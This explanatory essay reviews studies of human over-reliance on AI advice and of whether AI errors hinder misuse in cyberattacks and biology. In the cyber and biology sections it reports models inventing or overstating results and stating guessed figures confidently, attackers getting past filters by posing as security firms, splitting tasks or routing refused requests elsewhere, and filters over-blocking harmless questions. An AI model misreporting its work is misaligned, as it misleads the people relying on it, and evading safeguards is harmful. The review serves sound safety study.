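In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check a more accurate AI less by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was about 85% accurate, others had one that was about 75% accurate, and all knew which they had. Recruiters with the better AI followed it more often, spent less time on each application and judged the applicants less accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically clear on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but not in a count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters with no AI, and a group whose AI was always right did best.

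The recruiters had been told how good their AI was, but participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had to learn this from experience. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer to either all of the first four questions or none of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95% sure of. The table shows how often it changed their minds.

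| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, a false claim was about three times as likely to mislead them if the adviser had a good record rather than a bad one. If this ratio held in general, an adviser with a good record would have to make fewer than a third as many errors as one with a bad record to mislead people less often. But the two records differed as much as four answers allow, and a modest improvement in accuracy would probably change trust much less.

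Without feedback, the record made no statistically significant difference. In that case, people would get the full reduction in harm from better accuracy, because they wouldn't respond by checking less. They also wouldn't become more careful with a bad adviser. Many important decisions lack feedback, because the outcome comes late or never. People may still trust a system more because they hear from its developer or the news that it is accurate.

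People can also respond to accuracy in the right direction but too weakly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that failed to draw one, three or five out of ten diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool, with a 50-cent prize for a successful diagram, and their bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. For someone indifferent to risk, these bids imply expected success rates of about 54%, 48% and 42%, a range of only 12 points, while the success rates they had been shown differed by up to 40 points. This may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. The experiment also measured willingness to use the AI, which differs from willingness to check it.

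Knowing the subject protects people well from an AI's wrong answers. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant, which the researchers later replaced with a deceptive one without telling them. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, while those who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 points lower than without AI.

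### Tests with military decisions

Military accidents have come from both too much trust in automated systems and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two accidents that killed three people in 2003 in part to errors in the Patriot missile system and the habit of leaving it on automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

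Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised the rate by less than two percentage points. The rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate doesn't always mean better judgement.

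Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer on the easier images, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these cases, so ignoring good advice was much more common than following bad advice.

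The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description hardly affected the public. Training may explain the difference, but the two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. A test of ten images over a few minutes can't show how an officer would respond after months of correct advice.

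### Whether showing confidence helps

If people can't check everything, displaying the AI's confidence could help them choose what to check. To use it, they have to compare the AI's chance of being right with their own and consider how much a mistake would matter. A doctor who reads scans correctly 80% of the time has good reason to follow an AI that is 95% sure, and to look again when it is 60% sure. This works only if the AI has good discrimination as well as good calibration. Even then, an officer who is correctly told that a nuclear alarm has a 1% chance of being real must still decide how to respond.

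In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.

A stronger way to use the AI's confidence is to send people only the cases it is unsure about. This can fail if they also see the AI's answer, which can weaken their own judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions. The AI had got 76 of them wrong, so its low confidence had correctly picked out questions that needed human judgement. But people who saw its suggestions adopted them 61% of the time when they were wrong, compared with 77% when they were right.

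Showing people the evidence seems to work better than showing them a verdict. In a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the evidence an AI had collected helped people without making them over-reliant, while its verdict helped only when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages from a document with explanations written by a language model as aids for checking AI answers against that document. Both saved time, but people relied on the answers more and missed more of the wrong ones when they had the explanations.

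Fluent wording may be the main reason. In the five-question experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some students only the adviser's answer, without a conversation. The adviser changed 17% of these students' minds, compared with 42% in conversation. In another of their experiments, students had just watched the adviser get four questions wrong and rated it as often incorrect. They still accepted its answer 61% of the time on a question they had been unsure about, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

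Better explanations can also make people feel more certain without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Developers therefore have to measure what people do with a confidence display to know whether it makes a system safer. A direct test would be to show some people calibrated confidence figures and others inflated ones for the same answers, then count the errors each group missed.

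### When less checking does little harm

People sometimes do worse by overruling an AI than by trusting it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group, so the doctors who had it would have scored higher if they had deferred to it more.

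Over-reliance may also be weaker in real work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics, where doctors' notes were similar whether or not a chatbot had assessed the patient first. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

Software can also do some of the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. They caught it about 14% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check caught it 89% of the time, however long the session lasted. These results come from the company that sells the product. The testers also had no code of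 their own at risk, so developers protecting their own work might do better, but the gap is very large.

Human review added little to the automated check. People caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if human and automated failures had been independent. A second automated check also adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. This is likely if both are built on the same model, or if both rely on the monitored model's account of its situation, as the monitor of Mythos 5 did.

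### Larger decisions for trusted systems

Some evidence suggests that people give AI systems more freedom as they come to trust them. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. The reasons it gives include growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements in the product. The first two fit the worry about higher stakes, though people who keep using a tool may have been more trusting from the start.

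Armies also use AI to make more decisions with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American unit of 20 people using the Maven targeting system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Even if all 20 stay alert, each has far more decisions to check.

Organisations can let AI systems handle small matters without review and leave large ones to people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But people who have stopped reviewing routine work may have little recent practice when such a change comes up.

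### What operators would have to measure

An operator could measure each part of the calculation before and after an upgrade. To estimate the AI's error rate, experts who haven't seen its answers could judge a random sample of cases. The operator could also plant errors to measure what share people catch, and about 50 would be enough to distinguish a 90% catch rate from a 40% one. The operator would also need a record of the largest loss that each type of delegated decision could cause.

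*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how often people accept an AI's outputs as they tire, and having them regularly do the task without AI. Working without AI would also show whether they still have the skill to check the AI's work. A rising acceptance rate is hard to interpret on its own, because people should accept more from a system that is right more often.

Planted errors have to be about as rare as real ones, or the test will make people look more vigilant than they are. If one output in ten contains an error, people expect errors and search for them. If the real rate is one in 1,000, planting 50 errors at that rate takes 50,000 outputs. A coding agent could produce that many quickly, but a missile-warning crew would need years of realistic drills to see that many.

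## Do factual errors hold back people who would misuse AI?

Factual errors seem to hold back people who would misuse AI, as long as those people can't recognise the errors. More accurate AI is therefore not necessarily safer, because the same corrections that help a doctor could help someone who wants to make a weapon. The protection seems weakest in cyberattacks, where attackers quickly find out what works, and stronger in biology, where feedback is slow and much depends on skill.

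### A project with twenty steps

Suppose someone without training follows an AI's instructions for a harmful project with 20 steps, and any wrong step ruins it. If each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, the project has a 12% chance of success (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

A person who can tell when a step has failed can ask the AI again, which weakens the protection considerably:

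| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Can't recognise a failed step | 12% | 82% |
| Notices half of failed steps and retries each once | 32% | 90% |
| Notices every failed step and retries each once | 82% | 99.8% |

An attacker who can check every step and retry it once benefits as much as if the AI's accuracy rose from 90% to 99%. But retrying doesn't help if the AI makes the same mistake every time, and some steps allow only one attempt. In a cyberattack, for instance, a failed action can reveal the attacker, so an agent that can predict its own failures would be more dangerous in the wrong hands, as Barkan and colleagues point out.

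Better discrimination could also help an attacker, even if accuracy stayed the same. Suppose 16 of the 20 steps are 99% reliable and the other four only 54%, which still averages 90%, and the attacker can pay an expert to bring any four steps up to 99%. If the AI's confidence shows which four are weak, the chance of success is 82%. If the AI sounds equally sure of every step and the attacker has to pick four at random, the chance is about 13%.

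The public may still be in danger even if each attacker is unlikely to succeed. If 20 people each made one independent attempt with a 12% chance of success, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one succeeded.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of errors hindering an attacker. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the group broke into a handful of its targets.

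But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Factual errors don't seem to have been a large obstacle. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. An attacker can also check a stolen password in seconds by trying to log in.

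Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, doesn't repeat the warning about invented results in its account of cyberattacks. This is weak evidence that the errors have become rarer, since the company may not have mentioned them. But the report does describe attackers who have automated much of the checking. One attacker had the agents' findings re-tested to see whether they gave working access. Another group's agents tested attack code on copies of the target product and revised it until it worked.

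A lone activist described in the same report broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the work of AI agents, not in technical skill. Both findings cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught, but they suggest that a lack of expertise holds attackers back less than it used to.

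Physical projects usually give slower feedback, but people can still learn from a failure. Anthropic also describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

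*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and leading AI models with safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

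Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

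The trial was also too small to rule out a worrying effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

Errors appear to have been part of the problem. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

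Participants also needed practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Even a perfectly accurate AI might therefore have left many participants unable to do the work, and the trial can't show how much of the difficulty came from errors.

The models had looked much more useful in written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tasks at a computer as novices with only the internet. A test of knowledge can therefore greatly overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

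### Trials with trained biologists

People with more expertise should be better at catching an AI's errors. Anthropic has tested this with biologists who have PhDs but no background in weapons. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which these biologists had up to 16 hours to write a full laboratory plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

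| AI model used | Participants | Average number of critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The comparison between models is rough because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

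Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, fewer than 1% of plans would have none at an average of 4.3, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. A moderate fall in the average could therefore make flawless plans much more common, though Anthropic stresses that even a flawless plan would be hard to carry out.

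Experts who tested Mythos Preview also found that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps. Two months later, chemists found a similar fault in Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model stated figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or invented them. The only way to tell which it had done was to work the figures out again. When five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe on paper, every plan had at least one critical gap.

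A harmless exercise suggests that errors didn't stop capable users from gaining a great deal from AI. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the teams finished in 16 hours. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 system card, the specialists did slightly better, so the exact ranking probably means little.

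The September card gives the most direct evidence that errors hold back novices more than experts. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't tended to carry them into later work. Some of the model's figures were wrong by a factor of ten, and others were guesses.

Anthropic lists poor technical calibration among its reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the few specialists able to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It also says it is working to fix the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, including calibration. If Anthropic succeeds, the model will be a better research assistant, but the company will lose one of its reasons for considering the model below the danger threshold.

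The evidence is also limited for such an important judgement. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it the lowest possible score.

### Whether selective limits can replace errors

Keeping AI unreliable on purpose would be a poor way to protect the public. The errors would mislead doctors and vaccine researchers, while an attacker with expert help could still find many of them. Unreliable AI would also hamper defenders such as Anthropic's investigators, who relied heavily on Claude to analyse data from the espionage campaign.

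A better safeguard would restrict dangerous knowledge and leave the rest accurate. Developers can filter requests, reserve some abilities for vetted users, or leave dangerous material out of training. Leaving it out would offer some protection even if someone stole the model, unlike a filter on the company's servers. But it would deprive legitimate researchers of that knowledge, and an AI with a search tool might still find some of it.

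Filters have the same problem as nuclear warning systems, because what they are meant to detect is rare. Suppose ten out of a million biology requests belong to a harmful project. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine or ten harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that pass requests involving advanced biology research to an older Claude Opus model. It also began giving vetted users access to the biology abilities of Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch. This is one user's impression, but it shows how a cautious filter may send ordinary users' harmless questions to the older model.

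The best evidence that filters reduce harmful help comes from Anthropic's 2026 misuse report. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could be used to prepare for a pandemic or to cause one. Filters on the stronger models restricted the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

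Other cases in the report show how filters can fail. In one, a filter blocked a grant proposal for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that sold researchers covert access to AI models, and the platform's developer arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

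In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the filters let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, but this work could lead to new medicines or new poisons. The company doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It concludes that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such work, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biology abilities.

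Vetting individual scientists for honesty could miss a biological weapons programme like the Soviet Union's, which is Anthropic's own historical example. Thousands of scientists worked in that programme, and most believed that their research was basic or defensive. The report also includes no test of how well vetting keeps dangerous users out.

Separating good uses from bad ones may be even harder in computer security, where defenders and attackers look for the same weaknesses. The attackers in 2025 told Claude that they worked for security companies and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The 2026 report found no malicious cyber activity on the more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models. The protections may be working, but attackers may also have chosen easier models or escaped notice.

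Filters and factual errors both protect mainly against people without much expertise or money. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biology abilities without the filters, for example by stealing the model. As AI becomes more accurate and errors hold back novices less, filters could still do so, but only if novices can't switch to an equally accurate model without such filters.
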